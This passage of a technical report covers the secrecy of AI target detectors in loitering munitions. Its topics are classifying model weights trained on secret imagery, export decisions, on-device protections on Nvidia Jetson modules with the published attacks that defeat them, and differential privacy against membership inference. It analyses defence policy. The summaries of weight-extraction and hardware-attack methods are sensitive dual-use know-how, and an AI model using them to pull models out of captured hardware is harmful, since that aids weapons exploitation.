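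### The case for grading by what can be recovered

DoD's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), a manual for officials who write classification rules, takes a narrower approach to hardware. Officials may classify items that "reveal or could be exploited to reveal classified information", but they need not classify an item just because it is part of a classified product. By analogy, a model's weights would be classified if an enemy could use them to learn classified information, but not just because the training data included a classified image. Much of the disagreement is over whether "could be exploited" refers only to known methods, which the manual does not specify.

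Under the order, officials should not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need. This rule gives limited support to this approach, because the training images are already classified and people who reuse them must respect the original decision. The rule helps more with new facts, such as the finished detector's accuracy.

Having a model inherit the classification of its training data is burdensome for a weapon that its owner expects to lose. Soldiers would need clearances to handle the weapon and guarded places to store it, and allies might not be able to receive it. If a classified munition flew as often as the Hornet reportedly does, its owner would knowingly send about 110 classified computers a day towards the enemy. Militaries accept that risk for a few valuable aircraft, such as the RQ-170 that Iran captured, but classification would protect very little at 110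 a day. DoD's manual tells officials to consider whether classifying information can protect it effectively, and for how long.

The rule could also make the weapon worse. If a single Secret picture makes the whole munition Secret, the developer has a reason to leave such pictures out of the training data, even when they are the only good ones of a rare radar.

For expendable weapons, it is better to grade a model by what an enemy could recover from it, provided that officials judge by the most sensitive training image instead of the average one and leave a margin for better attacks. The margin should be wider for secrets that matter longer. A drone's picture of a radar that moved the next day may lose its value within weeks. A picture that shows the full resolution of a spy satellite could be sensitive for decades, and a developer should not train an expendable weapon on it. If the developer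 already has, it is safest to assume that the weights are as secret as the picture.

### What the official texts leave open

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the US government, issued a notice on AI in March 2026. ISOO (2026) prohibits staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to other networks not accredited for classified information. It also distinguishes systems that keep learning after deployment from ones that stay fixed. It does not cover the status of weights that a developer has already trained on classified data.

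DoD's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) lists attacks that infer whether particular data was used in training among the threats to AI development. It advises teams to document where their data came from, which can help in categorising the finished system, and to discuss with classification authorities the risks of combining data. However, the guide "does not delve into classification differences", though it refers users to existing policies for the most sensitive intelligence. DoD's classification manual has a long checklist of facts that may need protection. The checklist includes signature characteristics and the identification and priority of targets, which a detector's weights might well reveal, but it does not include the weights themselves.

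A rule may exist that outsiders can't read. In February 2024 an official at the Pentagon's AI office told DefenseScoop (2024) that the office was working on a classification guide for large language models. The manual bars the public release of classification guides, even unclassified ones. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, called for a classified annex on sensitive AI issues within 90 days, along with a strategy for baseline AI security practices.

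Without a classification guide, the decision may start with an engineer at a contractor. Under Obama's order, a contractor who creates something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A decision may be harder to get if the training images came from several agencies. The official in charge of a munition normally cannot declassify another agency's satellite pictures, so each agency would presumably want a say in whether the weights reveal them.

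The weights can also be more sensitive than any of the training data. Under classification by compilation, a collection of unclassified items can be classified if it reveals a secret that none of the items reveals alone. A developer might train a detector entirely on public photographs, yet the choice of which 12 vehicles it recognizes could disclose a war plan. DoD's manual requires that the combination reveal something new, so a large amount of data is not enough by itself.

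### Critical program information

Critical program information is the US defense term for the elements of a system whose loss would erode its military advantage. It can include software and hardware, and is a separate category from classified information. A program that identifies its model's weights as critical has to protect them, for example with anti-tamper engineering, even if they contain no secrets about the training data. The table shows how the two categories might apply to four invented detectors.

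| Detector | Classified? | Critical program information? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary truck detector trained on public pictures | Probably not | Probably not |
| A much better detector than any rival's, trained on public pictures | Perhaps, if its performance is secret | Probably |
| An ordinary detector that has memorised a secret satellite picture | Yes | Probably not |
| A much better detector trained on secret pictures that nobody can recover | Yes under inheritance, perhaps not otherwise | Probably |

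A munition's developer therefore has to consider how an enemy could use the model as well as what the enemy could learn from it. Removing every secret picture from the training data would not stop an enemy from installing a captured detector in its own drones.

### An export decision, step by step

Suppose an American company wants to sell a loitering munition with an infrared detector that recognises 12 types of vehicle. The company trained the detector partly on secret pictures.

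DoD's manual distinguishes disclosure, which means telling or showing a foreign government something, from release, which means handing over documents or equipment. A buyer of the munition receives the weights, even if a sealed case prevents the buyer from reading them. The company also has to decide whether to supply scores or only labels, and whether to include a training mode that accepts recorded video and the tools for changing the model.

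Unclassified weights may still need an export licence. *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (National Law Review, 2026), by lawyers at Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, warns that models can embed sensitive capabilities learned from controlled training data. Training on controlled technical data may therefore bring a model under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the main US rules on arms exports. A company may have export obligations before it ships anything, because letting a foreign engineer work on the training run can count as an export.

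The company could sell a reduced version of the detector that recognises only eight of the 12 types. Deleting four outputs from the last layer would be quick, but the earlier layers would keep whatever they had learned from the secret pictures. To make a safer export version, the company would have to train a new model without those pictures.

The company should also avoid deriving either version from the other. If it trained the export model first and then fine-tuned it on secret pictures for the US Army, the buyer would have the base model. Anyone who obtained both sets of weights could subtract one from the other, as with a public base. Training the two versions separately, from different random starting weights, removes this shortcut but costs more.

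A reduced version can still reveal something by what it lacks. A buyer who notices that the munition ignores a common radar may guess that the seller's best pictures of that radar are secret, or that one of the seller's allies uses it.

The buyer of an exported model will eventually want it retrained to recognize a new enemy vehicle. If the company that supplied the model does the retraining, the buyer has to send its own pictures abroad and wait for the result. A buyer that retrains the model itself normally needs the weights and the training software, which gives it white-box access.

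The F-35 is a precedent for a compromise. It identifies enemy radars using mission data files, its threat library. Several countries that fly the aircraft have paid for laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where staff prepare files for those countries' jets. Each country can adapt its library while the work stays on an American base. A joint laboratory could let countries adapt a detector in the same way.

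The comparison is imperfect because a mission data file is separate from the rest of the aircraft's software, so a laboratory can change the entry for one radar without affecting anything else. Adding a vehicle to an ordinary detector may alter weights that affect every other class, so the laboratory would have to retest the whole model. Separate adapters for each customer would be closer to the F-35 arrangement.

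The company would want the contract to forbid the buyer from opening the case, measuring the chip's emissions, training an imitation on the model's recorded answers, or lending the munition to a third country. Inspectors can check seals and count munitions, but they are unlikely to discover that the buyer has been recording the model's answers.

The contract should also specify who owns a model that the buyer has paid to retrain. The Bradley lawyers note that US procurement rules don't make this clear even for the Pentagon's own contracts. The government could claim ownership of fine-tuned weights because it funded the fine-tuning, even though the base model was a commercial product. A foreign buyer could make the same argument.

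US law generally requires a buyer to get American consent before passing on US weapons, but a hostile new government may ignore its predecessor's promises. After the 1979 revolution, Iran kept the F-14 fighters that the United States had sold to the shah. The seller can stop sending updates and spare parts, but this doesn't erase a model the buyer already has.

The company could build in a licence that must be renewed regularly for the munition to keep working. Buyers have good reason to refuse a weapon that the seller can disable. The White House memorandum itself requires US agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. It also directs US intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technology, and rival states presumably want American models just as much.

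None of these measures is reliable after a change of government, so officials should ask whether they would still approve the sale if a hostile state received the munition on the first day. If not, the company needs to remove more from the model before selling it.

### Ukraine's drone footage

The owner of the training data may have no part in these decisions. Hale reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (June 2026) that the company Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine, about 57 years of continuous video, to train AI models for autonomous targeting and drone swarms.

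The size of the collection offers some protection for typical frames, but less for rare scenes, such as the only close view of a new jammer. Drone video may also have altitude, coordinates or other flight data printed over the picture, which a careful developer would crop out before training.

Russia is unusually well placed to test models trained on this footage. It knows where its own vehicles were and can photograph them again. If it recorded the unencrypted video from a Ukrainian drone, it may hold some of the same frames, which would remove the usual obstacle to membership inference. A successful test could show that Ukraine had seen a hidden launcher and kept the pictures.

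How the law protects Ukraine's footage depends on who received it and on what terms. If Ukraine gave it to the US government in confidence, it would count as foreign government information under Obama's order. US agencies would have to protect it at least as strictly as Ukraine requires and presume that any unauthorised disclosure harms national security. Officials would still have to decide whether that protection extends to the weights of a model trained on the footage. If Ukraine or a Ukrainian company gave the footage directly to an American firm, the protection would come mainly from the contract and export law.

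The footage could influence weapons that Ukraine never sees. A firm might train a model on it and license the model to a drone maker. The US Army might buy the drones, and a third country might later import them. If that country lost a drone in another war, its enemy could sell the drone's computer to Russia. Ukraine would depend on the encryption in a device it didn't design, buy or lose to protect the footage. The White House memorandum also orders US agencies to set up joint exchanges of AI data and models, which could put the same model in many more systems.

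Ukraine could ask for some control in return for its data. Its contracts could limit training to a named purpose. According to the Bradley lawyers, the US government already does this for its own non-public data. The contracts could also require Ukraine's consent before anyone exports a resulting model, and prompt notice when a device goes missing. Ukraine could hold back recent footage until the units in it have moved, or let companies train only in its own data centre. Training there would protect the original videos, but not any information from them that leaves in the finished weights.

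Strict terms also have a drawback. Ukraine needs its allies to build better weapons, but a firm that has to ask permission for every export may choose to train on someone else's footage.

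## How well do on-device protections hold against an enemy with the hardware?

Researchers have broken at least one version of nearly every protection that a weapon's maker could use to hide a model, although several of the attacks targeted older chips or servers. Protection can still delay an enemy. In the briefing *Critical Program Information Identification*, Woods (2022), the Pentagon official responsible for anti-tamper engineering, says such engineering is meant to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of US weapons through reverse engineering. How useful a delay is depends on how long the secrets in the model matter.

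### From power-on to inference

Suppose a munition's maker has switched on every protection Nvidia documents for the Jetson Orin. When the power comes on, code built permanently into the chip checks the digital signature of the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The check relies on a key fingerprint that the maker has burned into fuses, tiny switches that nobody can reset. The bootloader then checks Linux in a similar way.

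Linux still has to unlock the encrypted storage. It gets the passphrase from a small program in the chip's trusted execution environment (TEE), which the processor isolates from all other software, including Linux. The program calculates the passphrase from a secret key and the chip's identity number. Linux then unlocks the storage and loads the model into memory, and the graphics processor runs the model to search for targets.

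| Step | Protection | Who switches it on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip starts the bootloader | Signature check against the fuses | The maker, over a cable | An attacker disturbs the chip so that it skips the check |
| The bootloader starts Linux | Second signature check | The maker, separately | Correctly signed software contains a flaw |
| Linux unlocks the storage | Passphrase from the TEE | The maker | An attacker takes control at this moment and gets the passphrase |
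| The model loads into memory | Memory encryption | Nvidia, by default | A program with administrator rights reads the weights |
| The network runs | Nvidia advises preventing physical access | Nobody can, after a crash | Emissions and answers reveal information |

According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the maker has to create the keys and burn the fuses, and the check based on the fuses ends at the bootloader. The maker can't add secure boot later by remote update. In *Can BootROM Secure Boot be enabled in the field via OTA*, a thread on NVIDIA's support forum, the company told a customer with devices already in use that each module has to be connected by cable and put into recovery mode, so a maker who forgot to burn the fuses would have to recall every munition.

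Storage encryption is also off until the maker turns it on. NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption* explains that even then, the section that holds the start-up files stays unencrypted because the bootloader can't read encrypted files. Anyone could therefore read a model file left there. The guide also warns that its sample keys are only for testing. If a maker leaves them in place, an enemy can look them up.

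### Why encrypted storage is not enough

A munition has to decrypt its own files, and NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption Concepts* describes how a Jetson module unlocks its storage at start-up without user interaction. Encryption still prevents a captor who removes the storage chip from reading its files elsewhere. But a captor who has the whole module can let it unlock the storage while looking for a way to take control.

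In *Secure Boot Bypass on NVIDIA Jetson for Linux* (September 2026), Kaiser, a researcher at the security company ONEKEY, demonstrated a flaw in Nvidia's own signed start-up software. It let someone with physical access take control of a Jetson and recover the key to its encrypted storage, even with secure boot switched on. The flaw affected the Xavier, Orin and Thor modules. Kaiser considers Nvidia's overall design sound, and Nvidia had fixed the Orin's software by the time ONEKEY published. The fix doesn't protect a munition that came down before its owner installed it.

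Nvidia had disclosed three related weaknesses in March. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026), from the Croatian computer emergency team's database, describes a failure to shut down the passphrase program after use. NIST's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026) describes how someone with physical access could alter the start-up commands. NIST's *CVE-2026-24148* (2026) describes an insecure default that could expose encrypted data across devices with the same machine ID. A drone factory could easily give its drones the same ID by copying one disk image onto all of them.

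A captor can also attack the chip directly. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) briefly disturbed the power supply of Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip used in Tesla's Autopilot. This defeated all of the chip's boot security and exposed keys used later in start-up. Red Hot Cyber reported that another researcher had found a flaw in the same chip's permanent start-up code, which no software update can repair. The Orin is two generations newer, so neither result necessarily applies to it, but a state laboratory with a supply of captured modules has time to look for similar weaknesses.

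The maker could keep the key in a separate secure element, a small chip designed to hold secrets. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes how researchers at a cryptocurrency wallet maker used a laser to run unapproved software on one such chip but did not break into its protected storage. That is a better result than most. However, a munition has to get the key out of the secure element to use it, so a captor who controls the main processor may be able to request the key just as the legitimate software does.

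### Memory encryption and trusted hardware

Once the model is in memory, an attacker with administrator rights can usually read it. In *Tessera*, Naskar (2026) used those rights to recover every weight of three networks from a Jetson AGX Xavier, the generation before the Orin, without exploiting a software flaw. The Orin has encrypted its main memory by default since a January 2023 software release. But NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption* describes the feature as transparent to software, which means the chip decrypts the data for any program with permission to read it. The encryption should hinder someone who probes the wiring between the processor and the memory, but not someone who has taken control of Linux, as Kaiser did.

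Recent attacks on servers suggest that memory encryption may not always stop probing. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. An earlier project had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The device let Chuang, Seto and colleagues extract the keys that fully updated Intel machines use to prove they are genuine, and signing keys from a protected program on AMD's newest server processors. According to SecurityWeek, two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on an older type of memory.

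These attacks work because the processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result every time, so an observer can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). Fixing this requires new hardware. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from what they promise to prevent, because servers normally stand in guarded buildings.

The Orin uses the same mode of encryption, AES-XTS. Its memory chips are soldered to the module, which makes it harder to insert a device. Chuang's group also needed control of the operating system. Nobody appears to have published the attack on a Jetson, but it would be unwise to rely on the soldering, since a captor can accept ruining a few modules while practising.

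An attacker may not need to touch the wiring. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's Milan server processors that extracted a root secret from their fuses. The chips use this secret to derive the keys that prove they are genuine.

Naskar proposes a chip that would decrypt the weights on their way from memory to the neural-network processor, so that they never sit in shared memory in readable form. The design would use an estimated 1.6% of the memory bandwidth. Nobody has built it yet, and it does not address attacks that induce faults in the chip or measure its emissions, two of the methods that a captor with a laboratory would try.

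### Splitting and disguising the model

The developer could run the whole network inside the TEE, where Linux can't read the weights. But *TensorShield* (2025) points out that the network would then lose the graphics processor's speed. A munition closing on a moving truck needs a fast detector. TEEs on small devices also have little memory of their own.

Many researchers have therefore tried to put only part of the network in the TEE. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, gives the example of DarkneTZ, which protects selected layers and so reduces the risk of membership inference. The other layers stay exposed, and if the developer started from a public model, an attacker can use that model to help reconstruct the protected layers. A later design, TEESlice, seems better in principle because it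 separates public from private weights before training and protects only the private ones. It suits a developer who adds a small adapter to a public detector, but not one who trained the whole network on secret pictures.

The TEE can also disguise the weights before giving them to the graphics processor. Suppose one row of weights is (2, 4, 6) and the TEE multiplies it by a secret number, 5. The graphics processor receives (10, 20, 30), does the heavy calculation, and returns an answer that the TEE divides by 5. The disguise hides the size of the weights but not their proportions. If the public base model has a row (2.1, 4, 5.9), a captor can match it to the disguised row and guess the secret number.

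Real schemes mix the weights much more thoroughly but have a similar weakness, because using the graphics processor is only worthwhile if the TEE can undo the disguise quickly. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke a recent scheme called ArrowCloak by exploiting patterns that remained in the disguised weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) found that changing the secret numbers more often can make the weights easier to recover, because each change gives the attacker another disguised version of them, although changing keys usually helps with ordinary encryption. Both papers concern language models.

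A developer can also lock a model so that it works properly only with a key held by the device. Oesch and colleagues cite an attack on one such scheme that inferred information about the key from the locked model and its output scores, without reading the key from the hardware.

### Hiding emissions

The main defence against measuring emissions is masking, which splits each sensitive value into random parts. A weight of 7 might become 3 and 4 in one calculation and 12 and −5 in the next, so a single measurement reveals nothing useful. Oesch and colleagues report that one group's masked circuits scored 4.7 to 5.4 times higher than unmasked ones on a combined measure of chip area and time. If the whole increase were in time, a detector that processed 30 frames a second would manage about six.

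Shuffling the order of the calculations adds less overhead, but researchers later recovered the order from the emissions. The review also discusses rearranging and rescaling a network's neurons at every start, which leaves its answers unchanged but makes measurements harder to combine. This method may fail when the developer stores weights as 8-bit integers, because of rounding.

Some weapons use reprogrammable chips, which let designers build in masking, voltage sensors and automatic key erasure. Such chips have been broken before, as when an attack called Starbleed defeated the encryption that protected the hardware design on one widely used family. A maker who buys Jetsons can't redesign Nvidia's circuits and would have to add any masking in software. BarraCUDA recovered only the first layers of a network, so most makers should spend their money on keys and start-up software first.

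### Erasing the model after a crash

Mercury Systems' *Protecting Drones In the Event of Compromise or Capture* (2026), a summary of a defence supplier's white paper, claims that a drone will yield "nothing of value" if it erases its data when it loses contact or detects tampering, but gives no test results. Loss of contact is also a useless trigger for an autonomous munition, which may have no radio link, like the Molniya, or may be designed to fly through jamming.

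A shock sensor could trigger the erasure on impact, but it must ignore a catapult launch and rough air. A drone that glides into deep snow or a net may therefore land too gently to trigger it, and these gentle landings are the ones that leave the computer intact. A violent crash will trigger the sensor, but it may also tear off the battery before the erasure finishes. The maker could add a timer that erases everything once the longest possible flight is over, and a small reserve of power to complete the erasure if the battery is lost.

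Erasing a key is much faster than erasing a model. A medium-sized detector takes up about 26 megabytes at 8 bits per weight, and a 256-bit key only 32 bytes. On an encrypted Jetson, the key to the data is in a small header on the disk, so the munition could overwrite just the header instead of the whole model. The maker has to test this on the hardware, because flash storage often writes new data to a different place and leaves the old copy for a while.

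Small failure rates add up across a fleet. If 100 munitions land intact and erasure works independently on 99% of them, the chance that at least one keeps its model is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Raising the success rate to 99.9% cuts the chance to about 10%. Failures are unlikely to be independent, since one design fault would affect every munition in a batch. An explosive charge, as in the Hornet's reported self-destruct mode, can also fail, and it endangers the crews who handle it.

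If a false tamper alarm makes a munition erase its target detector in flight, the munition still has a live warhead but can no longer recognise targets, so it needs a safe way to end the flight. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who can deliberately set off the tamper alarm may be able to disable the device. An enemy who learned to do this from a distance could stop a whole attack without shooting anything down.

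### Loading a key before each flight

A munition does not need to store a permanent decryption key. The launch crew could load a key over a cable just before take-off, and the munition could hold it only in working memory. An enemy who overran a depot would then find only encrypted files. If a munition crashed and lost power, both the key and the decrypted model would be erased, apart from fading traces in the memory chips.

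The cable also allows a check that is impossible in flight, in which the device must prove that it is running approved software before it receives the key. Oesch and colleagues regard this gatekeeping as the most useful role for a TEE. A launch station could refuse to arm a munition that someone had tampered with or that was running an outdated version of Linux.

Keeping the key only in memory makes a munition less reliable, because a computer that restarts in mid-air after a dip in voltage has no key and can't reload the model. A munition that lands softly with its battery connected also still holds everything in memory, at least until a timer expires. The keys have to reach crews near the front, who might launch a hundred munitions a day, and this makes their launch stations worth capturing. Giving each munition a different key limits the loss if a station is captured.

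The seller of an exported system has to decide who issues the keys. If the customer issues them, the scheme protects the model from the customer's enemies but not from the customer. If the seller issues them, buyers are likely to object, as they would to a licence that needs regular renewal.

### A cheap drone and a reusable aircraft

Suppose a drone costs $3,000, and a secure element, a reserve of power and the extra factory work add $150. That is 5% of the price, or $1.5 million for 10,000 drones. The same parts would add a negligible amount to the price of a $20 million aircraft. The aircraft can also afford sensors in its case that run on their own battery. If they erase the model by mistake, a technician can reload it after landing, which isn't possible with a drone that flies only once.

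This often justifies weak protection for a model used only in cheap drones. The maker can leave out masking and tamper sensors but still burn the fuses, replace the sample keys and encrypt the storage, which take labour but no extra parts. Woods reports the industry's complaint that "unnecessary anti-tamper hurts the warfighter" because the money could have bought new capability.

If the aircraft and the drone use the same detector, however, it is only as well protected as the copy on the drone, and the enemy will collect far more drones than aircraft. A sensible developer would train a separate model for the drone, leaving out the most sensitive pictures used to train the aircraft's model.

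### Do frequent updates make protection unnecessary?

Some secrets lose their value over time. If a developer replaces the detector every month and a captor needs two months to open the computer, the captor always gets an outdated version. Pentagon practice allows for this, since Woods lists advances in commercial technology among the reasons to review whether an element still needs protection.

The argument is weaker than it looks even for tactical secrets. Oesch and colleagues note that images designed to fool one network often fool separately trained networks too. Camouflage that defeats the spring model may therefore also work against the summer model. An old detector also still recognises tanks, so the enemy can install it in its own drones.

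| What the captor learns | When it loses value | Do updates help? |
|---|---|---|
| How to build a working detector | When the enemy has a better one | Hardly |
| Which objects the detector misses | When a new model no longer misses them | Partly |
| The target list | When the owner changes it | Partly |
| What took the training pictures, and where | When the source is no longer secret, perhaps after decades | No |

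The last row is the most serious. A new model doesn't change what the old one learned, and no update can recall weights an enemy has already extracted. If the developer trains each version on the same secret pictures, every release gives the enemy another chance to recover them, and succeeding with any one version is enough.

The argument from updates therefore holds if the developer can tolerate the enemy using the detector and trained it on public pictures or on drone footage that will be worthless in a month. It fails if the model was trained on satellite images that must stay secret until 2051.

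## Can a model be trained to reveal less?

A developer can train a model so that its weights hold less information about any single training picture, though this usually makes the model less accurate. Unlike encryption or a self-destruct charge, this kind of training still protects the picture after an enemy has extracted the weights. It does much less to hide facts about the training set as a whole.

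### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can change the finished model. Training involves random choices, so the same pictures can produce many different models. Let M be the training procedure, X and X′ two training sets that differ in exactly one picture, and S any set of possible finished models. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the standard definition. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such X, X′ and S,

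Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The parameter δ is a small allowance for exceptions, which researchers usually set well below one divided by the number of records. If δ is zero, including the picture can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and at most about 3,000 times as likely at ε = 8.

Nothing an enemy does with the finished model can weaken the guarantee, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. That makes it attractive for a satellite picture that must stay secret until 2051. But the privacy losses from separate releases add up. If a developer trains a new detector every month on the same secret pictures, with ε = 1 each time, and an enemy captures all 12 versions from one year, the combined ε is up to 12.

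### How private training works

The usual method, DP-SGD, comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). It changes ordinary stochastic gradient descent in two places. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which is about proving to outsiders that a developer really trained this way, sets out the steps:

1. The training computer takes a random batch of B pictures and calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each one.
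2. It shortens ("clips") every gradient longer than a fixed limit C:

   ḡᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise z with a standard deviation of σC for each weight, and divides by B:

   g̃ = (1/B) · (ḡ₁ + … + ḡ_B + z)

4. It updates the weights as usual, with g̃ in place of the ordinary gradient.

Suppose a network has two weights, and C and σ are both 1. One unusual picture has the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, so the computer shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). The noise on each weight is typically about 1, enough to hide that contribution. If a thousand pictures of tanks all have this same clipped gradient, they add up to (600, 800) and the noise hardly matters. The network can therefore learn what a thousand pictures have in common, but little that is specific to one of them.

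*How to DP-fy ML* (2023) explains that the computer has to clip each picture's gradient before averaging, because otherwise nothing would limit the influence of a single picture. Calculating the gradients separately makes each pass through the data take 10 to 30 times longer than in ordinary training, according to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025).

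A program called a privacy accountant tracks the total ε over all the steps. Adding up the ε of each step gives a valid upper bound, but often one that is far too high. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, describe a classifier whose total ε is 8,421 by simple addition but 10 by a tighter analysis. An official who reads "ε = 10" on a form should therefore ask how the developer calculated it. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that errors in privacy proofs are common, and *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) offers a corrected analysis of the standard method.

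The guarantee also fails if information about the secret pictures bypasses the noise. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, combines values from all the pictures in a batch, so the developer has to replace it. The average pixel values in the preprocessing settings also need noise if they were calculated from the secret pictures.

### The limit on membership inference

Suppose an enemy tests whether a developer trained on a particular photograph, and let S be all the models for which the test comes out positive. If the developer used the photograph, the probability of S is the test's true-positive rate (TPR). If not, it is the false-positive rate (FPR). Substituting both into the definition gives

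TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

This limit holds for every possible attack. A similar limit applies to how certain the enemy can become. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that when δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply the odds that the photograph was in the training data by at most e^ε. The table applies both limits to the ministry that had the leaked launcher photograph and started with a 1% suspicion.

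| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest probability of a leak after a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 17% |
| 5 | 15% | 60% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 97% |

At ε = 8 the formula limits the TPR to 298%, which rules nothing out. Even ε = 5 guarantees very little. The likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% of the training images in an unprotected CIFAR-10 network at this false-positive rate, and that result is within the formula's limit for any ε above about 4.4.

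### Why weak guarantees can still help

Even so, companies often use an ε of 7 or more. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the formal guarantee at that level "essentially vacuous" because it allows an attacker to be right 99.9% of the time. But the paper also notes that in tests by Carlini and colleagues, differential privacy with an ε of 8 or more was highly effective against the best attacks.

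Lowy and colleagues explain that differential privacy is defined against an attacker who already knows every training record but one. They studied a more ordinary attacker, who knows only a pool of records from which the developer drew half at random. For one simple private procedure, which chooses one item from a list, an ε of 7.5 kept this attacker's success rate to about 52.5% with some pools. Training a neural network is much more complex, so the figure does not apply to a detector, though the reasoning probably does.

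Private training also discourages memorising. In some of the tests in *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026), privately trained models fitted the training set much less closely than ordinarily trained ones and performed similarly on new data.

Direct measurements are encouraging. Erlingsson and colleagues attacked their ε = 10 classifier and found 7.8% of its training records at a false-positive rate of 5%, where guessing would find 5%. But they used a simple attack from 2018, which found only 8.9% even at ε = 100, so a modern attack might do considerably better.

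This informal protection is least reliable for the pictures a military most wants to protect. In Lowy's simulations it shrank as the data became more varied, because varied data contains outliers. A few pictures from a secret sensor would be outliers in a military dataset. A developer who adds one classified picture to a public dataset also gives the enemy almost exactly the knowledge that the worst case assumes. Feng and Tramèr showed that a tampered base model can push the leak close to the formal limit. In all three situations the developer should rely only on the formal guarantee, which requires an ε of about 1 or less.

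### What the guarantee leaves out

The definition covers one record at a time, but a military dataset often has many records of the same thing. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) states that if t records change together, ε becomes t · ε. Ten seconds of drone video contain 300 frames of the same launcher. With ε = 1 for each frame, the guarantee for the launcher is ε = 300, which is too weak to be useful.

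The developer can instead treat all the pictures of one launcher as a single record and clip their combined gradient. This protects the whole group, but it also limits how much the network can learn from it. Suppose a developer has 20 pictures of a rare radar and sets ε = 1 for all 20 together. If training without them has a 1% chance of producing a network that can recognise the radar, then by the definition, training with them has at most a 2.7% chance, plus δ. So training can't reliably teach a detector to recognise the radar from those pictures and also hide that they were used. The developer has to accept a weaker guarantee for the group or find other pictures of the radar that are not secret.

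Differential privacy does not hide the target list or the sensor type either, because it limits what a model reveals about any single picture, and these are properties of thousands of pictures. Property inference remains possible for the same reason. A privately trained detector with 12 classes still has 12 outputs for a captor to identify.

### The cost in accuracy

The most relevant figures come from tests on overhead images. *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* (2023) tested networks trained on only a few pictures per class, using EuroSAT (satellite images of 10 types of land use) and RESISC45 (45 types of scene, such as airports and bridges).

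| Privacy level | EuroSAT accuracy | RESISC45 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 79.6% | 22.0% |
| ε = 2 | 86.6% | 40.6% |
| ε = 4 | 90.9% | 55.5% |
| ε = 8 | 91.0% | 66.1% |
| No privacy | 96.5% | 87.0% |

A detector that must distinguish many similar vehicles would probably degrade more like a model trained on RESISC45 than one trained on EuroSAT. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for radar images.

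Starting from a large public model can reduce the accuracy lost to private training. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) cites a model that was first trained without privacy on a vast separate collection of images, then reached 81.1% on ImageNet at ε = 1. This works best when the secret pictures look like the public ones. Mokhtari and colleagues got 94.7% at ε = 1 on the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10, but techniques that helped there often failed on medical images. On photographs of the retina, their best network scored 69.3 at ε = 1, 80.8 at ε = 8 and 83.6 without privacy, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfection 100. The full loss from privacy may be larger than the gap between these scores, because the best non-private result by anyone was 95.1. They also left out retinal collections with fewer than 100 images, where they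 did not expect private training to work well, and a rare radar may have fewer pictures than that.

Private training loses less accuracy if the developer gives up some protection. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) protects the images but not their labels. Its model, trained from scratch, reached 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with 56.4% for standard private training. This could suit a developer whose labels are only the names of common vehicles.

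The evidence on object detection is poor. In *Lightweight and Privacy-Enhanced Detection Model on Aerial Imagery*, Oaphy, Khalid and colleagues trained a small YOLO detector to find damaged buildings in 1,025 aerial images and reported strong performance with differential privacy. But they set the noise using an ε for each step and didn't describe a running total. At ε = 1 per step, simple addition would give a total of 1,000 after a thousand steps. They also used mosaic augmentation, a standard YOLO technique that pastes several pictures into one training example. The same picture can therefore appear in several examples, and clipping each example doesn't limit the picture's total influence.

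The closest comparable task is locating people's joints in pictures. In *Differentially Private 2D Human Pose Estimation* (2025), the clipping limit, C, affected accuracy far more than ε did. With C = 0.01, average precision was 50.6 to 51.6 out of 100 for every ε from 0.2 to 0.8, and with C = 0.1 it was 40.4 to 43.0. A developer who tries private training once and gets a bad detector may have chosen the wrong limit. Trying many limits on the secret pictures also weakens the privacy guarantee somewhat, so it is better to tune on public ones.

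### Less overfitting and coarser classes

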